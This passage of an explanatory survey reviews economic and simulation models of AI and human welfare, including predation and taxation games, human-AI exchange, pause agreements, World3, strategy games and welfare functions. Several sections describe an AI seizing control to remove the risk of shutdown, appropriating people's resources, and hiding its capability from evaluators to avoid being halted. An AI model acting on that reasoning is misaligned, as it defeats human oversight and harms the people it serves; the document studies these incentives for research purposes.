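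Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough to hold back, because a digital system has no natural lifespan. But an AI that can invest what it seizes also has to consider the return. In the minimal model with a = 2, a unit of compute produces 2 units a year and loses 0.3 to wear, a return of 170% a year. An AI that could invest at that rate would seize everything now, however long it expected to last.

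The calculation also treats theft as taking only a year's output. A real seizure could also take stocks such as land, buildings and chips. The table gives the discount rate at which the AI switches from taxing to stealing when s is zero.

| Share of output taxed | Theft yields one year's output | Theft also yields wealth worth five years' output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 67% | 7.1% |
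| 60% | 150% | 11% |

An AI's patience therefore protects people much better if their output comes from skill, which an AI can't seize, than if it comes from land and machines.

The protection is limited even where it works. Thompson accepts that the same logic describes a rational slave-owner, who provides food, health care and education as long as these raise output. A patient AI might also commit to a fixed tax, because people invest more when they know what they will keep.

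Some researchers have proposed making AI short-sighted so that it has less reason to seek power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) finds that when people might still shut an AI down, the more the AI values the future, the more it gains by seizing control and removing that risk. But Thompson warns that short-sightedness could backfire if an AI has already taken over, since a short-sighted AI has no reason to spare its tax base.

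### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People move first, and the AI would steal any large surplus they produced, so they produce only enough to live on. They offer to make more zinc if the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

The AI can either buy the zinc later or ignore people and do something else now. If the zinc is worth 50 to it and the alternative is worth 20, it buys the zinc as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.4.

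The argument has a gap. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI cannot take its payment back. A payment that people use up at once, such as medical treatment, would be safer than money. The game also gives the AI no way to force people to work. In Thompson's tax game, the AI would rather steal what little people still produce than trade, but here it would rather trade. He justifies the change by assuming that people who produce only for subsistence have almost nothing worth the effort of stealing.

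### Exchange and care

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether people end up better off than they were before AI, which is a higher standard than avoiding total plunder. The paper also examines what happens as AI stops depending on them.

In Mohseni's model, people receive a share x of all resources and AI uses the rest. If people get too little to keep human labour and institutions going, AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would. This fraction measures AI's independence from people, from 0 (AI can produce nothing without them) to 1 (AI doesn't need them).

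AI can have two reasons to give people resources. In exchange, it pays for something it needs. In care, it values human welfare for its own sake. An AI without care produces κθ if it keeps everything and does without people, where κ is its capability. If it gives people a share x and keeps their help, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

1 − x > θ

Greater independence makes AI less willing to pay, but greater capability alone doesn't, because capability cancels out. Exchange can leave both sides better off only if 1 − θ is larger than both the share people need to be as well off as before and the share that keeps labour and institutions going.

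AI can make people's resources more productive, which reduces the share they need to match their old welfare. In Mohseni's welfare formula, they need a third of all resources if productivity triples and a tenth if it rises tenfold. The table shows the largest share AI would give up and the welfare that share provides, with welfare before AI set to 1.

| AI independence (θ) | Largest share for people | Welfare, productivity up threefold | Welfare, productivity up tenfold |
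|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

At full independence the largest share is zero, and people keep only what they could hold on to without a deal.

These are upper limits, and people may get much less. If bargaining fails, AI might outbid them for land and energy, or take what they have. To avoid this, people would accept a deal that leaves them worse off than before AI. Mohseni follows one illustrative path on which AI's independence and bargaining power both rise, with productivity up threefold. On that path, exchange stops making people better off when θ is about 0.34, half the limit in the table. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, a deal that benefits both sides exists in 62% of cases, but exchange produces one in 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and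 are not probabilities.

Once AI is fully independent, only care or the threat of costly conflict can keep people at their old level of welfare. Mohseni measures care by the weight α that AI places on human welfare, from zero to 1. If AI also has nearly all the bargaining power and conflict costs it nothing, α must be above

κ/(κ + s/e)

Here s is the factor by which people's resources have become more productive, and e is about 2.718. When s = 3, the required weight is 0.48 for κ = 1 and 0.99 for κ = 100. These values depend on the units used for the two sides' payoffs, but the weight rises towards 1 as κ grows whatever the units.

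That rise depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which is that AI's use for an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to people's. If s and κ rise together and stay equal, the required weight stays at 0.73. A rich enough world could therefore let an AI look after people with little sacrifice to its other goals, though an AI that didn't care about people would still have no reason to do so.

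### Whether human output stays worth having

Thompson and Mohseni disagree partly because they use different standards. An AI that taxes people heavily forever is a success by Thompson's standard but may be a failure by Mohseni's. They also make different assumptions about the future. In Thompson's tax game, the AI collects the same amount T every year, whereas in Mohseni's model, what people contribute shrinks towards zero as AI becomes independent.

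Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the tax base would last, since the AI's computing power is worth more in work that only it can do than in making zinc. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something. What they add must also be worth more than the resources they use. Scarce land and energy posed the same problem for comparative advantage in the economic models.

Thompson's calculation can include this decline. Suppose the value of human output to the AI falls by a fraction q each year. With s at zero, the AI goes on taxing if

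δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − T/S

With a tax of 40 out of 100 and a discount rate of 10%, the AI keeps taxing as long as the value of human output falls by no more than 34% a year. It would therefore keep taxing if that value halved every two years, as it might if human output competed with computing that halved in price at that rate. If the value halved every year, the AI would take everything immediately.

In the slower case, patience only postpones the problem, because tax revenue falls from 40 to 5 after six years and to 0.04 after twenty. If the AI could earn 5 a year by using people's land and energy itself, it would want them gone after six years, however patient it was. Thompson concludes that full predation requires a short-sighted AI and people who cannot punish it and have nowhere to flee. In this calculation, it can also happen because human output is no longer worth the resources it takes.

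Thompson discusses an AI that needs nothing from people, and suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm it does. But they would have to pay with something it wants, and it may want nothing they have except the resources they live on. Mohseni's historical comparison is the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Their owners were patient and had an encompassing interest in them until machines could do the work more cheaply.

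Other models partly support each side. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people who are good at coordinating others move into teams of AI workers and keep their jobs as AI improves, while people who are better at production do not. But only one in eleven workers in that example is a coordinator, coordinators' wages also fall, and AI never gets better at coordination. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will remain useful for a time as the final check on AI's work, because unchecked work can create legal liability. It describes this advantage as precarious because AI also gets better at measuring and checking.

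If AI stops buying from people, even voluntary trade can drain their wealth. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people and an AI. For one unit of wealth, the first person can get services worth 100 from the AI or 5 from the second person. The second person can get 80 from the AI or 100 from the first. The AI spends whatever it earns on itself, so a unit paid to it never comes back to the people. The paper concludes that both people do best not to buy from the AI. This holds for the first person only if they are very patient. If the same unit passes back and forth between the two people, the first gets 5 every second round, which is worth more than a single 100 from the AI only if the discount factor is above about 0.975.

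Refusing to trade also requires people to act together. Mohseni shows that if AI can buy the same input from several groups of people, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Competition between AIs helps people more, but it can't raise their share above 1 − θ, because no AI will bid more than human help is worth to it.

A group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, keeps its leverage much longer. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% needs no care from AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs α of at least 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, mainly because Mohseni gives them less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

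### Stopping while it is still possible

People who expect AI to bargain harder later may want to halt its development while they still can. Both sides might do better if AI could promise to keep today's terms, but an AI that will be much stronger can't credibly promise that. In a worked example, Mohseni finds that if AI doesn't care about people, they halt it in 65% of later situations even though both sides could have gained from continuing. The share rises to 86% when α is 0.8, because a moderately caring AI offers a better deal today and people have more to lose. It then falls to 43% when α is 0.99, and to zero once α is slightly above 0.995.

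People also need to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by hiding its capability, provided that it gives up little by hiding and evaluators often miss it. Even an AI that cares about people would have this incentive, so catching an AI hiding its capability wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

### How long rivals can hold back

Halting AI is harder when rival countries are developing it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two governments, a leader and a follower six months behind, that could agree to pause development. The danger is that one government secretly continues, and AI itself is no longer a player.

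Gan's capability index runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, AI takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the index and about three months to get through the second.

This shape depends on several assumptions. The total of 18 months is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Half of all compute goes to capability research throughout, and quadrupling that compute only doubles the speed of research. With the same compute, AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start would. If the total stayed at 18 months, the halves would take about 11 and 7 months without this tenfold speed-up, and about 14 and 4 months with the speed-up but constant compute. The speed-up therefore contributes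 more than compute growth to the faster second half. The midpoint also depends on how the scale was constructed, and a different index would put it elsewhere.

The late rush affects when a pause should start. A government that waited until halfway through the index would have about three months left, and Gan places three-quarters of the cumulative risk of catastrophe in that second half.

The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can progress, because both countries' stocks of compute keep growing while capability research is stopped. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheated after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, although neither country's AI would have improved in the meantime.

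The leader has that catch-up time to discover the cheating and restart. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race openly, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. By backward induction, a leader that discovers cheating will restart, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. The follower can then expect 3.2 from cheating if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it doesn't, so it prefers to comply if the chance of detection in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

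A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring to reach 32%. With Gan's prices, this monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the catch-up time in months. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference in value between a pause and a race, so the agreement needs a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost | Payoff from the pause after monitoring |
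|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff from the agreement falls below that of a race. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China. Even before month 18.9, the agreement relies on incentives to discourage cheating and doesn't make it impossible. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

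The date is sensitive to Gan's inputs, which are illustrative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from it | never |

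Extending the 18 months of full-speed progress to 36 hardly changes the result, moving it to 19.1, partly because Gan refits the model to keep the follower's initial catch-up time at 12 months. The growth rate of compute matters far more. Gan also gives a formula for two equal rivals, in which cheating is worthwhile only if it produces a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress. If compute grows fourfold a year, as in the main example, their pause can last 12.4 months. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock has recently, the pause can last 16.6 months.

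The payoffs assume less danger than the scenario, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

Gan also assumes that falling behind during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the end of the index first, in month 39.6. If only arriving first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

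Finally, the agreement restricts research but not the number of chips. If the two countries also froze their stocks of compute, and inspectors could verify the freeze, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling.

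## Stock-and-flow simulations and playable games

Most of the models so far are small enough to solve on paper or in a few lines of code. Some modellers instead combine population, industry, food and politics in one large simulation, and others design tabletop games in which players make the decisions. Both approaches cover more factors, but they make it harder to tell which assumption produced a result.

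### World3

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics in the 1950s and 1960s as a way of modelling with stocks, flows and feedback loops. A team led by Dennis Meadows built on his work to make World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). This report to the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, politicians and scientists, presented 12 scenarios for the years 1900 to 2100.

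World3's stocks include population, industrial capital, cultivated land and persistent pollution, according to *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows' summary of their 2004 update. The model also has a limited supply of non-renewable resources. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies two reinforcing loops that drive growth in the model. More people have more children, with a delay of 15 to 30 years, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest in more capital.

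Growth stops because resources become harder to extract as they run down, so extraction uses a rising share of capital. Suppose, for illustration, that the capital not used for extraction produces a third of its own value each year, 30% of that output goes into new capital, and 7% of all capital wears out. When extraction uses 5% of capital, the capital stock grows by 2.5% a year. At 30% it stops growing, and at 60% it shrinks by 3% a year. Farms then get less fertiliser and machinery, food runs short, health services decline and the death rate rises. Unlike in the minimal model, output here affects how many people survive.

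Delays can turn a slowdown into a collapse. Pollution takes years to damage health and harvests, so the economy keeps growing past the level it can sustain.

In the business-as-usual scenario of the 2004 update, industrial growth reverses a few decades into this century, and population starts to fall around 2030. Doubling the supply of resources lets industry grow for 20 more years, until pollution cuts harvests. A scenario that adds pollution control, better farming and more efficient use of resources ends the century with just under eight billion people living about as well as people did in 2000. Industrial output still declines from about 2040, because the technologies use up capital that could have gone into growth.

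### Prices and technical progress

Economists objected almost immediately to Forrester's predictions. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes a 1973 paper by William Nordhaus, who asked whether anyone's economic forecasts for the next 130 years should be taken seriously. Forrester had predicted that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990, and Nordhaus thought he had done so without economic theory or data.

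Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, set out the objection more precisely. He argued that World3 ruled out continuing technical progress and didn't let producers replace scarce inputs with abundant ones. To show how much this mattered, he wrote a much smaller model with fixed land and a limited stock of resources. With his parameter values, it gives

growth of output per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1m)/0.8

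where h is the rate of technical progress, n is population growth and m is the share of the remaining resources that the economy uses each year. Nordhaus set n at 1% and m at 0.5%. Without technical progress, living standards fall by about 0.3% a year, or by roughly a quarter in a century. They rise if progress is faster than 0.25% a year, and the historical rate in developed countries was 1% to 2%. At 1%, people end the century about two and a half times as rich.

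The formula assumes that other inputs can replace resources fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is below 1 and nobody finds ways to use less of the resource, output eventually shrinks as fast as the resource does. Nordhaus accepted that even perfect markets could not prevent this, since prices reflect scarcity but can't remove it. He concluded that theory alone could not settle the dispute.

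Meadows and colleagues reply that World3 does include markets and technology. Investment moves almost without delay to where society needs it, and the model includes birth control, resource substitution and improvements in farming. But technology requires capital and energy, and it serves whatever goals a society has. They also call the model optimistic, because it has no wars, corruption or epidemics.

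This reply answers the charge that World3 leaves out technology, but not the calculation about continuing progress. A single doubling of resources lasts only until growing consumption uses it up, so scenarios of that kind were bound to end in decline. The 2004 version comes closer to meeting the objection because it added a technology sector that responds to shortages.

### Comparing World3 with data

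Graham Turner compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used newer data and a later version of the model. Its closest matches were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

Nebel and colleagues refitted the model, using an algorithm to adjust 35 parameters and bring it closer to eight data series, mostly covering the past 50 years. The overall error fell by 18%, and the model still showed a collapse starting between 2024 and 2030.

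Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The fit for human welfare, food and resources got worse. Adjusting so many parameters at once can improve the overall fit while making parts of the model less realistic.

The larger problem is that nearly all the data come from the period of growth, when scenarios with very different endings look similar. The first section's exponential and logistic runs were also hard to tell apart after five years. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the date of the peak and draw no conclusions from the path after it, because a collapse would probably change the social and economic relationships that the model keeps fixed.

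According to Nordhaus, World3's 1992 baseline had food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the next three decades, but no such fall occurred. The data therefore support World3 much better as a rough description of past growth than as a forecast of collapse.

### Adding data centres

*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) adds AI to the 2004 version of World3 as a source of pollution. A fraction of industrial output goes to AI, and each unit of that spending produces carbon emissions and electronic waste. The amounts per unit fall to a set minimum as technology improves.

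They compared this version with business as usual. Pollution peaked later and 4% higher.

| Year | Extra pollution with AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% |
| 2040 | 3.8% |
| 2060 | 21.7% |
| 2080 | 37.3% |
| 2100 | 45.4% |

The last figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because by 2100 pollution has fallen far below its peak in both runs. The direction of the result was also certain in advance, because AI's only effect in this version is to add pollution. It doesn't raise productivity, speed up research or use up minerals.

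Compute isn't a stock in this version either. AI spending follows industrial output, so AI shrinks when industry collapses. Guliyeva and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and suggest building a separate AI sector with its own stocks of computing capacity and materials. Such a sector could feed AI's output back into industry, as the compute-driven growth models do.

### A simulation of AI governance

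A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, used system dynamics to study whether regulation can keep up with AI. The bottom layer of its model contains the technology and the market, the middle layer contains present and expected harms, and the top layer contains the political response.

Advances in AI attract investment and provide better research tools, which speed up further advances. But advances also harm the public and make AI harder to control. Growing public anger leads to regulation, which slows AI down. Activists strengthen this balancing loop, while companies weaken it by using their growing wealth to lobby against a pause. Better AI helps safety researchers, but they also have to control more powerful systems.

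Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1, a common scale with no natural unit. For capability, 1 means artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The model represents scandals and accidents, which happen suddenly, as a smooth "incident rate".

The team's clearest result comes from a smaller model of a growing capacity and a limiter that chases it. One pair of equations that behaves this way is

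change in capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

change in limiter = b × (capacity − limiter)

The runs below start with a capacity of 1 and no limiter, with a = 0.5.

| Years elapsed | Capacity, b = 0.25 | Capacity, b = 0.5 | Capacity, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 23 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 296 | 11 | 2.0 |

If regulation responds more slowly than capability accelerates, growth is exponential. If the two rates are equal, growth is linear. If regulation responds faster, capability levels off, though not necessarily at a safe level. With b at 0.51, for example, capability levels off only at 51.

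In the full model, every step between an incident and a new law takes time and loses some of the pressure for action. With five steps that each passed on 80%, about a third of the pressure would reach the end. The team therefore thinks transparency laws could matter a lot if they shorten the government's response to incidents. A public overreaction could also make up for some of the loss.

These conclusions come from the structure of the diagram, not from measured rates. The team didn't test how the results change across reasonable parameter ranges, and it describes such a model's output as somewhat arbitrary. It also revised the model whenever a run looked implausible. That is a sensible way to find gaps in an argument, but it means a plausible-looking run can't count as evidence for the team's beliefs.

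Other work diagrams feedback loops without simulating them. Moosavihaghighi's *Analyzing the Impacts of AI Development and Adaptation on Human Life* draws loops from AI to economic growth and more investment, and from AI to unemployment, inequality and regulation. The diagrams have no rates, so they can't show which loops would be stronger.

### Intelligence Rising

A tabletop game replaces some of these equations with players' decisions. In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the United States, China and a technology company from each country. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

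A turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", which shows what each discovery makes possible. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Teams accumulate research capacity, money, and military, cyber and "soft" power. The game doesn't track human population. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a full game takes four to five hours.

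The same storylines recurred. Companies told governments that safety mattered, then neglected it themselves. Teams spied on each other and stole AI models. The American and Chinese sides formed opposing blocs, and the trailing side often attacked before its rival could deploy the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down were rare, and someone usually broke them. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, facilitators almost always offered it a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it.

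Games tended to end better when states cooperated early or paused before AI became too advanced. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game made them more worried about a war over AI. They also came to think that agreements protecting each side's independence are essential.

Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The designers deliberately made companies outpace any government that didn't act early, so the finding that governments react too late is partly built into the game. Gaining power is one way to win, which encourages teams to hoard it. When several teams deploy advanced AI, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If three teams each had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed about 51% of the time.

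The Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together, though nobody told them to act as one. Most players were Europeans or Americans, so this pattern mainly reflects how they imagined China would behave. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI or were training to, so ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain why nobody waited. A simpler explanation may be that players near the end of a long session wanted to see how the story finished.

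The record is also limited, because the three facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the study.

### Browser games

Browser games about AI are usually incremental games, in which players accumulate something and spend it on accumulating faster. This is the same reinforcing loop as in the minimal model's compute-driven regime.

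In The Choice Before Us, the player runs a small AI lab. A rival soon appears and steals resources if the player builds too slowly. If the player builds too fast without alignment, everyone loses. Later, the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and be shut down. The player wins by building limited AI tools that help people without replacing them. The designer, Nick, says the game isn't a simulation and that he made trade-offs to keep it fun.

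In AI Lab, players buy computing power, train models and keep the models' alignment from decaying. Its first phase lasts about 20 minutes and has no rivals, so the pressure to cut corners comes from the need to deploy something useful before revenue collapses.

The best-known game of this kind, Universal Paperclips, puts the player in the position of an AI that makes paperclips.

| Game | What the player accumulates | What ends the game | Where people appear |
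|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice Before Us | Resources and AI capability | Safe tools, or a disaster for everyone | As users of new medicines and other inventions |
| AI Lab | Compute, trained models and revenue | Revenue collapses | Mainly through revenue |
| Universal Paperclips | Paperclips and the means to make them | The universe runs out of matter | As customers, early on |

None of the three is built around a human population that grows or shrinks. In Universal Paperclips, this omission conveys the game's point, because the player can finish without noticing when people stopped mattering. In AI Lab, the omission lets a profitable laboratory count as a success regardless of what happens to everyone else.

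### How winning conditions decide the lesson

In a small example, the best time to launch an AI depends on how winning is defined. A laboratory could launch now with a 50% chance that its AI is safe. Each turn of safety work adds ten percentage points to that chance, but after each turn a rival has a 25% chance of launching first. The rival's AI has a 50% chance of being safe.

| Turns of safety work before launch | Chance of launching first and safely | Chance that whoever launches first does so safely |
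|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 58% |
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% |

With the same rival and the same odds, how long a player should wait depends on the scoring. A player who has to launch first should never wait, but one who wants a safe outcome, whoever achieves it, should wait three or four turns.

The rival's speed also matters. If its chance of launching each turn were 5%, even a player who had to launch first would do best to wait all five turns. The Choice Before Us has a rival that punishes slow building, so players learn that delay hurts them. But the designer chose that behavior, so the game can't show whether real competitors would act the same way. Its safety framework also makes the optimistic assumption that cheating will probably be caught. In the previous section's model of a pause, minimum monitoring would usually fail to catch cheating in time.

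Dividing play into turns can distort how players treat agreements. In Intelligence Rising, a team that secretly breaks an agreement has about two simulated years before anyone can respond, whereas real governments can respond within days. Betrayal also becomes more attractive on the final turn because no one can punish it later, while real governments don't know when their dealings with each other will end.

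Researchers could separate the players' behaviour from the effect of the rules by giving similar groups versions of the game that differ only in scoring or turn length. The 43 games don't allow this comparison because their core rules hardly changed. If teams still refused to wait when everybody shared a single score for human survival, that would be much stronger evidence of a human tendency to race.

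Games may be more useful for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players became more willing to take very large changes seriously and learned how easily other people's choices can defeat a good plan. These are the facilitators' impressions, which they planned to check with surveys and interviews. Players may remember losing a game better than they remember an essay, so they may also retain assumptions that the designer made up.

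## How welfare is counted and how that changes the verdict

The welfare function in a growth model determines which outcomes count as good. Two people can accept every number a simulation produces and still disagree about whether the outcome is good if they use different welfare functions.

### Three ways to count people

Total welfare is the sum of the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. Average welfare is that total divided by the number of people. Existing-people-only welfare counts only people alive at the start.

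All three need a measure of how good a year of one person's life is. A common choice is

welfare of one person = 6 + ln(c)

where c is consumption as a multiple of its starting level. Everyone starts at 6, and zero means that living is no better than being dead. The 6 comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The values that Americans put on avoiding death imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption.

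The table applies this to the minimal model after 50 years, per person alive at the start. It assumes that the original population die at a rate of 2% a year, which leaves 37% alive by year 50.

| Case | Consumption per head | Total welfare | Average welfare | Existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Year 50, people live on wages, either run | 1 | 9.9 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Year 50, people own the compute, a = 1 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
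| Year 50, people own the compute, a = 2 | 397 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 4.4 |

If people live on wages, total welfare rises, average welfare stays the same and existing people's welfare falls. It falls only because some of them die, which happens in every run, so comparing runs is more informative than following one run over time. Public ownership scores higher on all three measures, and so does the faster run.

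Total and average welfare can rank outcomes differently when population differs. Suppose people own the compute in the faster run, but their number shrinks by 1% a year instead of growing. After 50 years, each person consumes 887 times as much as at the start, and the population is 61% of its original size. Total welfare is 7.8, lower than the 9.9 in the growing population on flat wages. But average welfare is higher in the shrinking population, at 12.8 compared with 6, and existing people are also much better off there.

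*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that total and average welfare can both lead to conclusions most people would reject. An AI that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Hanson's uploads, who multiply until wages barely cover their costs, come close to this. An AI that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing. The paper also describes a welfare function that counts only the worst-off person.

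Inequality affects average welfare too. If 1% of people own all the compute in the faster run, average welfare in year 50 is 6.1 instead of 12.0, although average consumption is the same. Models with one representative household apply the formula to average consumption, so they would give 12.0 in both cases. Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* warns that AI-driven redistribution could greatly harm welfare even while the economy grows.

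### Discounting with a changing population

Modellers usually give later years less weight. If they discount future welfare at rate ρ and the population grows at rate n, the weight on year t in total welfare is

e^(nt) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−(ρ − n)t)

Counting everyone therefore means discounting one person's welfare at ρ − n. With ρ at 2% and n at 1%, the weight on year 100 rises from 0.14 to 0.37. If only existing people count, their number falls by 2% a year, so the effective discount rate is 4% and the weight is 0.02.

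The way welfare is counted changes the value of faster growth. If people own the compute and ρ is 2%, total welfare summed over all years is 2.4 times as high in the faster run as in the slower one. The ratio falls to 1.7 for average welfare and 1.4 when only existing people are counted, because most of the extra consumption comes late.

If the population growth rate n is as high as the discount rate ρ, total welfare over all time is infinite and the formula can't rank two growing economies. Growiec and Prettner add that a modeller can replace ρ with ρ − n only if the choice under study doesn't affect population growth. So a modeller can't use this shortcut in Lo and Zhao's model, where AI determines whether the human population grows or shrinks.

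### How much risk more consumption is worth

Suppose an AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold if it worked and kill everyone if it didn't. With logarithmic utility, the formula used so far, success would raise welfare from 6 to 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the probability of extinction is below 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

If welfare is instead 7 − 1/c, it also starts at 6, but a tenfold rise in consumption brings it only to 6.9, so the acceptable risk is about 13%. Welfare can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so the acceptable risk never exceeds about 14%.

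Economists describe the difference with a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. It is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for 7 − 1/c. Welfare has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1, but caution that people's attitudes to their own consumption may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

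In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones uses these formulas to ask when society should continue developing AI. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, where ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

That value starts at six and rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it reaches ten after consumption has grown 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is five, which is already below the starting value of six, so society should never start in either case.

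A second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

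With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. This is half the 14% in the example above because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same benefit. Lower mortality matters more because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only infinite consumption, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero, since extinction would mean losing a future of almost unlimited value. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that a very low discount rate makes a risk of about 91% acceptable.

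Most of that result comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so halving deaths makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. The effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable. In another example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

### Counting only people alive now

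Longer lives have an even larger effect if future generations don't count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is much lower under less optimistic assumptions. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%. If people discounted their own future at 3% a year, it would be about 44% even with the full 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers delaying AI while safety research reduces the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

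Life expectancy alone is a crude standard, because it would justify killing 97% of people at random if the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years. Jones notes that his own model similarly treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent everything that later generations might have done.

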